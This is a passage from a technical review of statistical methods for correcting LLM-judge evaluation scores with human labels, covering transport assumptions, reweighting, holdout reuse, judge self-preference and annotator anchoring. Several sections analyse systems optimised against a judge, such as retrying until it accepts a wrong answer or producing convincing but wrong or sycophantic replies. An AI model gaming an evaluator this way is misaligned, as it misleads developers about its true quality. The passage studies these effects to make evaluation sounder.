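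In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this on pairs of real chatbot replies. The first reply won about 51% of the test pairs, and they varied its share of wins in the labelled pairs from 30% to 70%. The average bias of the misclassification correction stayed below 0.007. Their own method, a form of conditional calibration for graded scores, was off by 0.14 at both extremes. So the claim holds for the shift that Lee and colleagues had in mind. But both tests changed only the mix of the two classes, not the kind of outputs within each class.

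A judge's error rates can differ between two sets of outputs even when the judge and prompt are the same, because each rate is an average over the outputs in that set. Lee and colleagues' justification for the assumption, that evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both sets, is therefore not enough. Suppose wrong answers are either obvious or convincing, and the judge accepts 10% of the obvious ones and 90% of the convincing ones. If the share of wrong answers that are convincing rises from one in eight to three in four, the false-positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.70, even though the judge still accepts each kind at the same rate.

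Optimisation favours outputs that the judge accepts, so among wrong answers it favours the convincing ones. In Wang's training runs, for example, the judge accepts more answers while accuracy on held-out problems stays flat or falls. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the assumption may fail if length, style or prompt type affects the judge differently across datasets.

The size of the resulting error has a simple formula. Define

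drift = true score × change in sensitivity + (1 − true score) × change in false-positive rate

where the true score is the new system's. With exact old labels, the errors of the two corrections are

difference correction: drift − (1 − J) × change in true score

misclassification correction: drift / J

where J is the old value. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives both expressions for comparisons between successive versions of a system, and Fiedler has an equivalent of the one for the misclassification correction. In the optimised system the drift is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.23. The difference correction is therefore 0.23 too high, and the misclassification correction 0.33 too high.

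When two versions are close in quality, the misclassification correction with old error rates can be worse than no correction. Li tested this on 20 pairs of successive coding agents, using 250 real software issues where automated tests had established whether each fix worked. The average error in the estimated difference between versions was 3.8 points with raw judge scores and 19.5 points after correcting with the earlier version's error rates. Some of the increase is noise, because J was sometimes so small that about a quarter of the bootstrap resamples gave no usable result.

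Fiedler's example is more extreme. On biology questions, the judge accepted 99% of correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting Gemma's score with error rates measured on Qwen gave 0.24, when the true score was 0.77. Gemma was about five points better than Qwen, but the corrected comparison put it 33 points behind, and every value in the confidence interval had Gemma behind. Neither study involved systems optimised against the judge, so error rates can differ enough to cause serious mistakes even without such optimisation.

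Some kinds of optimisation do preserve one of the other relationships. If the developer adds a filter that withholds every answer the judge rejects, only the answers the judge accepted before remain. Of these, 87% are right, so conditional calibration gives the correct score. The misclassification correction gives an impossible score of (1 − 0.20)/0.70 = 1.14.

Conditional calibration can also fail if the system instead retries until the judge accepts an answer. Suppose the model always gets the same 60% of questions right and the other 40% wrong. With enough retries, it will find a wrong answer that the judge accepts for every question in that 40%. The true score is still 0.60, but conditional calibration gives 0.87.

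### Conditioning on length and other features

Lee and colleagues suggest relaxing their assumption by grouping outputs by a feature such as length. The developer estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long answers, corrects each group's results, and combines them. This works if the judge's error rates within each group are the same for the old and new systems. The new system may write more or fewer long answers, but its long wrong answers must be as convincing to the judge as the old system's were.

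In the worked example, length would explain everything if the numbers were as follows.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, before and after | 0.875 | 0.975 |
| False-positive rate, before and after | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Share of all right answers, before | 75% | 25% |
| Share of all right answers, after | 25% | 75% |
| Share of all wrong answers, before | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of all wrong answers, after | 25% | 75% |

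These figures reproduce the overall error rates from before and after optimisation. After optimisation, the judge accepts 56.5% of short answers and 94.5% of long ones. Using the old labels to correct each group separately gives (0.565 − 0.10)/0.775 = 0.60 for the short answers and (0.945 − 0.90)/0.075 = 0.60 for the long ones, which matches the true score.

In practice the estimate would be too noisy to use. The 200 old labels include only about ten long wrong answers, so the estimate of the judge's false-positive rate on them is typically off by nine or ten points. After division by 0.075, this error moves the estimate for long answers by about 50 points. The problem is general because optimisation moves the system towards the kinds of output where the judge discriminates least, and the old system may have produced few of them. Applying the difference correction separately to short and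 long answers would be much more stable, but it would give 0.70, which is still ten points too high, though better than 0.83.

The feature also has to capture everything about the outputs that changed the judge's error rates. Length would not reveal the wrong total in Wang's arithmetic example. The developer may not know which feature matters until people look at the new outputs.

Li tested a stricter form of conditioning, which compares outputs only with others on the same task and with the same outcome. This removes one benign reason for error rates to change: a better agent may solve tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise. If that were the only reason, the judge would be equally likely to accept a failed attempt at a given task whichever agent made it. Li tested this by shuffling the agents' names within these groups, and found that the verdicts did depend on the agent for all three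 judges of coding agents and all four judges of customer-service agents.

### Mean transport and full surrogacy

*Causal Judge Evaluation* treats the judge's score as a surrogate, the term medical researchers use for a cheap measurement that stands in for an outcome they care about. The developer uses the old labels to fit a function f, which predicts the human label from the judge's score and perhaps other features. Averaging f over the new system's outputs then estimates its true score. The error of this estimate is

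true score − average of f = average of (human label − f) over the new outputs

Landesberg and Narayan's mean-transport condition requires the right-hand side to equal zero. Conditional calibration uses a function of this kind. In the worked example, the average difference on the optimised system's outputs is −0.16, so the condition fails.

Full surrogacy, a condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, is much stronger than mean transport. It requires that once the judge's score and the other features are known, the human label does not depend on which system wrote the output. Here, an accepted answer would need to have the same 87% chance of being right under either system. If f correctly describes how the human label depends on the score and features, full surrogacy implies mean transport.

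Mean transport can also hold without full surrogacy, because errors can cancel. Suppose f overrates a system's mathematics answers by ten points and underrates its writing by ten points. If half the questions are mathematics and half are writing, the overall estimate is right, but it would become wrong if the mix of questions changed.

The condition restates what it means for the estimate to be unbiased, so a developer can't use it to predict whether old labels will work. It is useful in practice because they can test it by labelling a small random sample of the new outputs.

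Landesberg and Narayan did this with five system configurations answering the same prompts, though the reference labels came from GPT-5, not people. They fitted f on the outputs of Llama 3.3 70B. It passed the test on a second run of the same model, on the same model with a different system prompt, and on the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed on a model told to give unhelpful, confusing answers, which it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The passes are encouraging for ordinary changes of model or prompt, but they are little evidence about systems optimised against the judge, because none of the five had been.

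Collecting more old labels does not help when transport fails, because they make f more accurate for the old system but not for the new one. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) has this limitation, with 288 labelled outputs and a separate target set of 300. It notes that a larger labelled sample would narrow the interval, but the result would still depend on the assumption that the judge's errors are the same on both sets.

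Even when an old calibration applies, the number of old labels limits precision. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) develops a method that places new models on a scale derived from historical human comparisons, using only judge comparisons for the new models. As the evaluator adds judge comparisons, the variance of scores that depend on this scale approaches a floor set by the historical comparisons alone.

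### The surrogate paradox

A change to a system can raise the judge's score and lower the true score, even when the two scores are positively correlated. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Causal Judge Evaluation* gives the example of sycophantic replies, which get high scores from a cheap judge but are of little value to users.

Suppose the optimised system in the worked example had also become less accurate, with a true score of 0.50 instead of 0.60. With the same sensitivity of 0.95 and false-positive rate of 0.70, the judge would accept 82.5% of its answers. The judge's score would have risen by about 20 points while the true score fell by 10. The judge's verdicts would still be informative about individual answers from the new system, since 58% of accepted answers would be right, compared with 14% of rejected ones.

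The paradox can't occur if the judge is better than chance and its sensitivity and specificity stay constant, because a higher acceptance rate then requires a higher true score. The same is true if the share of right answers for each verdict stays constant. But a correlation between judge and human labels on a single system doesn't establish either condition. A developer who validated a judge against human labels on last month's system therefore can't rule out that this month's system is worse, even if the judge scores it higher.

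### Reweighting old labels

The developer can also reuse old labels without assuming anything about the judge's errors. If the new system is six times as likely as the old one to give a certain answer, the label on that answer should count six times. Formally, each old output gets the weight

weight = probability that the new system writes it / probability that the old system writes it

Multiplying each human label by its weight and averaging over a random sample of the old system's outputs gives an unbiased estimate of the new system's true score. The old system's probability cancels, which leaves each label weighted by how often the new system would produce that output. The same weights can be applied to residuals.

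In the example with two kinds of wrong answer, the share of convincing ones rose from one in eight to three in four, so their labels would get six times the weight and the labels on obvious ones about 0.29 times. The reweighted false-positive rate is 0.70, which is the correct value.

Reweighting old labels requires overlap, which means that the old system must have had some chance of writing every output that the new one writes. If training has taught the new system a kind of wrong answer that the old one never gave, the old labels don't cover it, and reweighting them can't correct for that.

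Overlap can be poor in practice even when it exists in theory, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time). If the new system is 5% more likely to write each token of a 200-token answer, that answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few outputs then dominate the average. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports that the weighted samples for three of the four new configurations had an effective size below 1% of the actual sample size. Even for a second run of the same model, where every weight should be 1, the effective size was only 26% of the actual size, apparently because the recomputed probabilities were unreliable.

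Landesberg and Narayan smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size to more than 80% of the nominal size. The estimates still put pairs of systems in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. They explain this with a lower bound on the standard error:

standard error ≥ σ × α / √(β × n) × √(1 + χ²)

The bound applies to any region of possible outputs, where α is the share of the new system's outputs that fall in the region, β is the old system's share, and n is the number of old outputs. χ² measures how differently the two systems distribute their outputs within the region, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of the label for any single output in the region. If β is small, few of the old outputs resemble what the new system writes, and smoothing the weights cannot increase their number.

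Suppose raters reverse their verdict on the same answer one time in ten, so σ is 0.3. Suppose also that there are 200 old labels, that 90% of the new system's outputs fall in a given region, and that χ² is zero. The standard error is then at least 2 points if 90% of the old system's outputs also fall in that region, and at least 8.5 points if only 5% do.

Landesberg and Narayan estimated β for a region containing 90% of the new system's outputs. The estimates were 80% for the second run of the same model, 49% for the changed prompt, 26% for the unhelpful system and 19% for the larger model. They advise against relying on reweighting when β is below 70%. The bound counts only the noise in repeated labels of the same output, so it is zero if each output has one fixed label. Reweighting can still be very imprecise in that case, because a few labels receive most of the weight.

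Reweighting works much better for best-of-n selection. The system can return an answer only if it appears among n draws from the underlying model. It is therefore at most n times as likely to return that answer as the model is to write it in a single draw, so no weight can exceed n. With eight candidates, 200 old labels on the model's unselected answers are still equivalent to at least about 25 labels after reweighting.

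The developer can also compute these weights from the judge's scores, without token probabilities. If there are no ties and an answer outscores a fraction F of the model's other answers to the same question, its weight is n × Fⁿ⁻¹. Carried-over labels can therefore correct for this form of optimisation, provided the model, the questions and the judge are unchanged.

### What the judge's scores show without fresh labels

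Without assumptions about the judge's current error rates, any true score is compatible with the observed acceptance rate. An acceptance rate of 0.85 could come from a system that is always right and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85, or from a system that is always wrong and a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.85. Judging more outputs doesn't help, because there is one equation and three unknowns (the true score, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate).

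If the developer can set limits on the error rates, the result is a range. Suppose sensitivity is between 0.90 and 0.95, and the false-positive rate is between 0.20 and 0.70. The true score is highest when both rates are at their lower limits, which gives 0.65/0.70 = 0.93. It is lowest when both are at their upper limits, which gives 0.15/0.25 = 0.60. So the optimised system's true score is between 0.60 and 0.93, and collecting more judge scores cannot narrow this range.

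The lower end depends heavily on how far the developer thinks the false-positive rate could have risen.

| Highest false-positive rate allowed | Lowest possible true score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.85 | 0.00 |

A limit of 0.50 would exclude the true score of 0.60. Old labels can't justify any of these limits by themselves, because they don't show how much the rate has changed since people made them. The acceptance rate can occasionally show that the limits are wrong. For example, an acceptance rate of 0.97 would be impossible if sensitivity were at most 0.95 and the false-positive rate at most 0.70. But the actual acceptance rate of 0.85 is compatible with all the limits in the table.

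A range for each system's score may be enough to compare systems if the difference between them is large. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* considers three comparisons with estimated differences of about +2, +7 and −17 points. If each system's score could be wrong by up to five points, each difference could be wrong by up to ten, so only the sign of the last one is certain. The five-point limit is an illustration, not a measured error.

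*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on error rates for a different purpose, to make estimates more precise. It estimates the true score and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood, restricting the error rates to intervals. These intervals come from human labels on the current system, so the method still needs fresh labels. When labels are scarce, its mean squared error is up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, or about 30% lower when it treats groups of outputs separately.

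Shen and colleagues also study what happens if the analyst fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values. The variance shrinks as the sample grows, but the bias remains, even though the sample includes human labels on current outputs. So a developer who combines fresh labels with error rates from an earlier system can still get a biased answer. With very few labels, the precision gained by fixing the error rates may be worth a small bias, but with many labels it isn't.

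Judges that compare pairs of answers have the same problem. Analysts often try to remove a judge's preference for long or elaborate answers by adding a term for it to the Bradley–Terry model, which infers the quality of each item from its wins and losses. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons alone can't separate quality from a preference of this kind. In their model, the judge's preference depends on each item's apparent quality:

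apparent quality = quality + c × x

where x records whether the item is elaborate and c is the strength of the judge's preference for elaboration. Adding any amount d to the quality of every elaborate item, and subtracting d from c, leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. If an elaborate answer looks one unit better than a plain one, it might be one unit better in quality, or equal in quality and one unit more elaborate to the judge's taste.

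Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real judge comparisons. Every value of c fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Software still reports a single value of c because the analyst has supplied a prior, which in effect assumes that quality and elaboration are uncorrelated. In their tests, the correction helped when this correlation was low and did harm when it exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. If optimisation has made a system both better and more elaborate, the correlation could easily be above this threshold.

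One proposed remedy is to collect trusted labels on at least ten of the items being ranked and use them to decide whether the correction helps. The other is to show the judge the same content in a plain version and an elaborate one. Both versions have the same quality, so any difference in the judge's preference must come from the presentation. This can measure the effect of elaboration without human labels, but the evaluator has to know which feature to vary and be able to vary it without changing whether the answer is right.

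## Theory: three kinds of independence between labels, judge and system

Evaluators often ask for "independent" labels or an "independent" judge, which can mean that the labelled items have not influenced the system, that they have not shaped the judge, or that the judge and the system share no model family, prompts or training signal. A correction with fresh labels requires the first two kinds of independence but not the third. Evaluations that use uncorrected scores or carried-over labels do require the third.

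| Does the estimate depend on it? | Uncorrected score | Carried-over labels | Fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled items have not influenced the system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled items have not shaped the judge | No | Yes | Yes, unless the evaluator uses cross-fitting |
| Judge and system are unrelated | Yes | Yes | No |

### Labelled items that influence the system

Human labels always depend on the system, because people label its outputs. The correction fails only if the labelled items also influence the system. Labelling another system's outputs is no safer, because those labels would have to be carried over to this one.

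The optimised system in the worked example has a true score of 0.60 and an acceptance rate of 0.85. Suppose the developer trains it on good answers to 200 prompts, then has people label its new answers to the same prompts. It now gets 95% of these right, but still only 60% of all others. Every label is accurate and current, but the system's answers to these prompts no longer represent its answers in general. The average residual on them is about +0.01 instead of −0.25, so the corrected estimate is 0.86.

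### Choosing the best of fifty versions

Labelled items can also influence the system through selection, even if nobody trains on them. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions, has people label each version's answers to the same 200 prompts, and ships the version with the highest corrected score. All 50 versions have a true score of 0.60. Each corrected estimate is unbiased and has a standard error of 0.035, the same as for the optimised system with 200 labels.

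If the 50 errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest is 2.25 standard errors on average. The winner's corrected score is then about 0.60 + 2.25 × 0.035 = 0.68, which is 8 points above its true score. Its 95% interval contains the true score only if all 50 errors are below 1.96 standard errors, which happens with probability 0.975⁵⁰, or 28%.

| Versions compared | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance that its 95% interval contains the true score |
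|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.054 | 78% |
| 50 | 0.079 | 28% |
| 200 | 0.096 | under 1% |

In practice the errors are correlated, because an easy set of prompts raises every version's score. If the correlation is 0.5, the overstatement in the winner's score falls to about 0.056.

Choosing by corrected score is still sensible, because some versions usually are better than others. If the true scores also varied with a standard deviation of 0.035, the winner would appear about 11 points better than the average version, and about half of that lead would be real. It is a mistake, though, to report the winner's score from the labels used to pick it. Labelling its answers to a new random sample of prompts gives an unbiased estimate. Relabelling its answers to the old prompts doesn't, because the old sample still includes the prompts that happened to suit it.

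If the developer fixes the 50 versions in advance, a wider interval also works. Dividing the 5% error rate among the 50 versions raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.29 and widens the margin to ±0.115, enough to cover an overstatement of 0.08.

### Repeated queries and the reusable holdout

Developers rarely fix their versions in advance. They look at one version's corrected score, change something, and measure again on the same prompts. Each new version depends on the labelled set through the earlier results, so counting the versions tried is no longer enough. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for holdout sets, the data that researchers keep back to test their models.

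They show the danger with a simulation on pure noise. The training set and the holdout set each contain 10,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. An analyst keeps the attributes whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero in both. About one attribute in twenty passes this test by chance. A classifier that combines votes from 500 of these attributes is right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new data. Each attribute predicts the holdout labels only slightly better than chance, but these advantages add up over 500 votes.

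The damage depends on how much the analyst learns about the holdout set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, cites Russo and Zou's upper limit on the average bias, which depends on how much information an analysis reveals about its data. When the analyst chooses among k versions, the limit is the standard error times √(2 ln k). With 50 versions, the limit is 0.098, not far above the actual bias of 0.079.

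Dwork and colleagues therefore put an algorithm, Thresholdout, between the analyst and the holdout set. It handles each query in four steps:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to estimate, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The algorithm compares its average on the training set with its average on the holdout set.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
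4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise hides the contribution of any single holdout item, a property called differential privacy. The number of queries can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of queries on which the training average is badly wrong grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the noise simulation, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the true accuracy.

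The proof allows any first guess in place of the training average, so an evaluator could use the judge's raw score and keep the human-labelled prompts as the holdout set. With an ordinary system, the raw score would usually be close enough for the budget to last, but a system that exploits the judge would make it wrong on query after query and soon use up the budget. The method also wouldn't save much labelling on open-ended tasks, because people would still have to label each new version's answers. It would only let the developer keep using the same prompts.

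The guarantee is also far too weak to be useful with a few hundred labels. For 50 queries, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about five million labels, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues don't intend its constants for direct use, and their own experiment uses much looser settings. In practice, it is better to reveal less to the developer. If developers learn only whether each version passed, and stop after two failures in 50 attempts, at most 1,276 different histories of results are possible, vastly fewer than if they see every score to three decimal places.

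### Optimising a corrected score

Optimising the corrected score instead of the raw one does nothing to prevent judge hacking if the correction is a fixed constant. Suppose the average residual on the first version was −0.02, and the developer subtracts 0.02 from every later version's acceptance rate. The version with the highest raw score then also has the highest corrected score.

The same is true during training. Group-relative policy optimisation uses only the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of them has no effect. The misclassification correction with fixed error rates subtracts one constant and divides by another. If the divisor is positive, this also preserves the order of the versions and at most changes the size of the training steps.

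New labels on each version's own outputs do change the ranking. But the developer is then choosing by human labels plus sampling error, so the problem of the fifty versions returns. A correction that differs between answers, such as a larger deduction for long ones, also changes the ranking. However, this is in effect a new judge, and the system can learn to exploit its errors too.

### When publishing a measure changes what it measures

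A score can change a system even if nobody trains the system on it, because developers respond to what evaluators publish. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) notes that in machine learning this often appears as distribution shift, because deploying a model changes people's behaviour and therefore the data.

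The theory writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it minimises the average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

θ\* minimises the average loss of θ over data from D(θ\*)

Retraining on new data then does not change the model. Repeated retraining reaches such a point if the loss is well behaved and changes in the model affect the data weakly enough.

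For example, suppose an evaluator publishes a deduction for the judge's leniency, and developers respond to a larger deduction by optimising harder against the judge, so that the judge's overstatement in the next round is 0.10 plus half the published deduction. If the evaluator starts with a deduction of 0.02, the next overstatement is 0.11. If the evaluator then publishes each new overstatement as the next deduction, the overstatement rises to 0.155, then 0.178, and approaches 0.20. Along the way, each published deduction is too small for the systems that respond to it. If each extra point of deduction led to a full extra point of overstatement, the overstatement would keep growing without limit.

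Li, Li and colleagues (2025) were the first to extend prediction-powered inference to this setting, in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) develop the method further in a longer paper with the same main title. In each round, the analyst collects new labelled and unlabelled data from the distribution the current model has produced, and applies the correction with a fixed predictor and a newly tuned weight λ.

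The new difficulty is that a sampling error in one round changes what happens in the next. For a single parameter, Gao and colleagues' formula is

variance after the next round = slope² × variance so far + sampling variance of the next round

where the slope is how strongly the next result responds to the current one. In the example the slope is 0.5, so the variance settles at 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33 times what a single round's data would suggest. In a lending simulation with a slope of about 0.57, Gao and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals which ignored the inherited error covered the current target only 89% of the time. An analyst who fitted the model once, on the initial data, had intervals that covered the stable point only 4% of the time.

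Another experiment tested a language model that learns when to answer in a fast or a slow mode. In each round, the winning attempt out of five at each question supplied the training label. The feedback was so weak that ignoring the error inherited from earlier rounds made almost no difference, though the interval from a single fit covered the stable point only 85% of the time. None of these experiments involves a system that learns to fool a judge. The theory also assumes that small changes in the deployed model produce small changes in the data, which may not hold when a system suddenly discovers a new exploit.

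Inherited error matters only when predicting where further optimisation will lead. A fresh random sample of the current version's outputs is enough to estimate its true score, whatever feedback produced that version.

### Labelled items that shape the judge

Labels can shape a judge through fine-tuning, worked examples in its prompt, or the choice of an acceptance threshold. In the extreme case, a judge memorises the 200 labelled answers. Its residuals on them are all zero, so the correction is zero. If the judge accepts 85% of the other answers, the "corrected" estimate is 0.85 even though the true score is 0.60, and the uncertainty about the judge's bias, as estimated from the residuals, is zero.

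Ordinary fitting has a milder version of this problem. With least squares, fitting 20 parameters to 200 labels makes the residual variance look about 10% too small, and fitting 100 makes it look about 50% too small. Song and colleagues call this reuse of labels double-dipping, and found that on housing data it produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

The simplest remedy is to fit the judge on half the labels and estimate its bias on the other half. This is valid, but with only 100 labels for the correction, the interval is about 1.4 times as wide as 200 would give for the same judge. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use every label for both purposes, but never for both with the same judge. With 200 labels and five groups, their cross-fitting procedure works as follows:

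1. Divide the labelled answers at random into five groups of 40.
2. Fit five judges, each on the 160 answers outside one group.
3. Have each judge score the 40 answers that it has not seen, and subtract these scores from the human labels to get 200 residuals.
4. Have all five judges score every unlabelled answer, and average all these scores.
5. Add the average of the 200 residuals.

This is unbiased because each judge's 40 held-out answers are a random sample that was not used to fit it. The proof for a fixed judge therefore applies to each of the five judges, however inaccurate they are.

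The confidence interval needs one more condition because the five judges share most of their training labels, so their errors are not independent. Zrnic and Candès assume that the fitting is stable, meaning that as the number of labels grows, the separately fitted judges come to give nearly the same scores, whether or not those scores are right. Zrnic and Candès estimate the variance by refitting the judge on many random subsets of the labels (30 in their simulations).

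In a test on deforestation in the Amazon, with a few hundred field labels and satellite images of the whole forest, cross-fitting gave narrower intervals than either splitting the labels or ignoring the images. The intervals also varied less between repetitions because the result did not depend on one arbitrary split.

Chen and colleagues combine cross-fitting with the tuned weight λ, which gives poor judges less influence. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, use cross-fitting to recalibrate an existing judge by learning what human label to expect for each score. In large samples, their estimate is at least as precise as one based on human labels alone, even if the recalibration is poor. Lee and Kim show that, for some simple fitting methods, a single fit is enough if the analyst enlarges the variance to account for the number of fitted parameters.

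Cross-fitting only works if the evaluator can repeat the whole fitting process without the held-out group. With 200 answers, an automatic prompt search can run five times, each time leaving out a different 40. A developer who has rewritten the judge's prompt by hand after reading all 200 can't redo that work as if 40 were unseen, and so needs new labels for the correction.

### Judges that are related to the system

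A judge may favour outputs from its own model or from models in the same family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) measured this with nine language models that each answered 596 prompts and judged all the answers. Three trained people also rated every answer, because a judge that scores its own answers highly may simply have written better ones.

Their regression model is, in simplified form:

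judge's rating = judge's general leniency + slope × human rating + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT models scored their own answers higher than human ratings would predict. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. Some models also favoured other models in the same family.

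The error left after correction depends on which model's answers were labelled. In one of their illustrations, a judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own answer 0.65, when both deserve 0.50. The residual for the other model, which is the correct score minus the judge's score, is +0.10. Adding that residual to the judge's score for its own answer gives 0.75, which is worse than no correction. Fresh labels on the judge's own answers give a residual of −0.15, which brings the score to 0.50.

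If the judge adds the same bonus to all of a system's scores, correcting them with fresh labels loses no precision, because the variance of the residuals is unchanged. Blind spots shared by the judge and the system do reduce precision, as in the classification task that Dorner and colleagues considered. An unrelated judge may therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but it can still be wrong, so its scores also need correcting. A judge from a different company is still related to the system if the system trained on its scores. Researchers in information retrieval have been particularly worried about this form of circularity.

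### Annotators who see the judge's verdict first

Labels can also come to depend on the judge if annotators see its verdict before they label. Many annotation tools show the verdict and ask a person to confirm or change it. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

Suppose annotators who would have disagreed with the judge accept its verdict 40% of the time. For the optimised system, the average residual shrinks from −0.25 to −0.15, and the corrected estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The judge also appears more accurate, because recorded disagreements fall from 31% to about 19%. With 200 labels, the 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.76, which is narrower than before and excludes the true score. Cross-fitting can't remove this bias, because the judge's verdict has already influenced the labels.

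Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested anchoring in a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators. The annotators marked which themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing costs, appeared in quotations from community discussions. Some worked unaided, while others saw a language model's suggestions, either as text or already highlighted in the form. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. When the researchers used these labels to score language models, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

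Standard quality checks might not have revealed this. Annotators with suggestions were more confident, and they failed the attention checks no more often than the others. On the main dataset they also took longer, averaging 66 to 91 seconds per quotation compared with 54 for those who worked unaided, though they had an extra question to answer. The themes were open to interpretation and people often disagreed about them even without help, so anchoring may be weaker on tasks with clear answers. But an optimised system's convincing wrong answers may be hard to assess even on those tasks.

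*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) is more optimistic, concluding that annotators remained critical of the suggestions. They corrected many suggestions and accepted around 70%, a rate that did not rise as they worked through the data. A steady acceptance rate is evidence against growing trust in the model, but it doesn't show that people would have chosen the same labels without the suggestions. Showing that requires a comparison with unaided annotators, like the one Schroeder and colleagues made.

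The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. According to the essay, developers often feed corrections made this way back to the judge as examples, so the judge learns from labels it has already influenced. Having people grade before they see any verdict prevents this anchoring. But the essay notes that grading long answers against complex criteria without help is difficult and inconsistent, and that people revise their criteria as they read more outputs.

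## Simulations and benchmark studies: how well corrections work on ordinary systems

To test a correction, researchers need to know the true score. They can simulate a judge with chosen error rates, or take a dataset in which every output already has a trusted label, hide most of the labels, and check whether the corrected estimate comes close to the average of all the labels. Corrections have done well in both kinds of test. But the systems in these studies had not been optimised against the judge. Most of the tests also drew the labelled outputs at random from the system under evaluation, so they provide little evidence about how well corrections work with labels carried over from another system.

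### Simulated judges

Lee and colleagues simulated the judge from the opening example (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7) with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true scores between 0 and 1. The 95% intervals around the raw acceptance rate almost never contained the true score, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The intervals around the misclassification correction contained the true score about 95% of the time at every value. The results were the same for other combinations of sensitivity and specificity using 0.7 and 0.9, and with 500 labelled outputs.

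The intervals are wide, at about ±10 points for a true score of 0.5. Lee and colleagues narrow them by choosing how many right and wrong answers to include in the labelled set. They start with ten of each, roughly estimate the two error rates, then add more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. This requires a stock of answers that people have already marked, since nobody knows which are right before labelling them.

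Their simulated distribution shift changed only the share of right answers in the labelled set. The simulation contained no text, so wrong answers could not become more convincing.

Suppose the 200 labels still come from a system on which the judge's false-positive rate is 0.30, but the rate on the evaluated system is higher. For a true score of 0.50, their variance formula gives roughly the following results.

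| False-positive rate on the evaluated system | Average corrected estimate | Share of 95% intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.36 | 0.55 | 83% |
| 0.45 | 0.63 | 28% |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | under 1% |

A rise of six points in the false-positive rate is enough to make the interval miss three times as often as it should.

### Human votes on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues then used real votes from Chatbot Arena for six older models, including GPT-4, Claude v1 and LLaMA-13B. Each model's true win rate was the share of votes it won against randomly chosen opponents. These rates ranged from 0.21 to 0.85. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of replies. In each of 100 trials, the researchers picked a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample and estimated the win rate on the other 90%. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials,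 depending on the model. With only 100 trials, these percentages are uncertain by about four points.

The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality such as FastChat-T5 and Alpaca, which were only six points apart. This width limits how often the corrected scores put all six models in the right order.

| Judge | Share of votes used as labels | Right order from raw scores | Right order from corrected scores |
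|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, and a correction estimated from few labels added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. A developer who only wants to know which ordinary system is best may therefore do better with a good judge's raw scores than with a poorly estimated correction.

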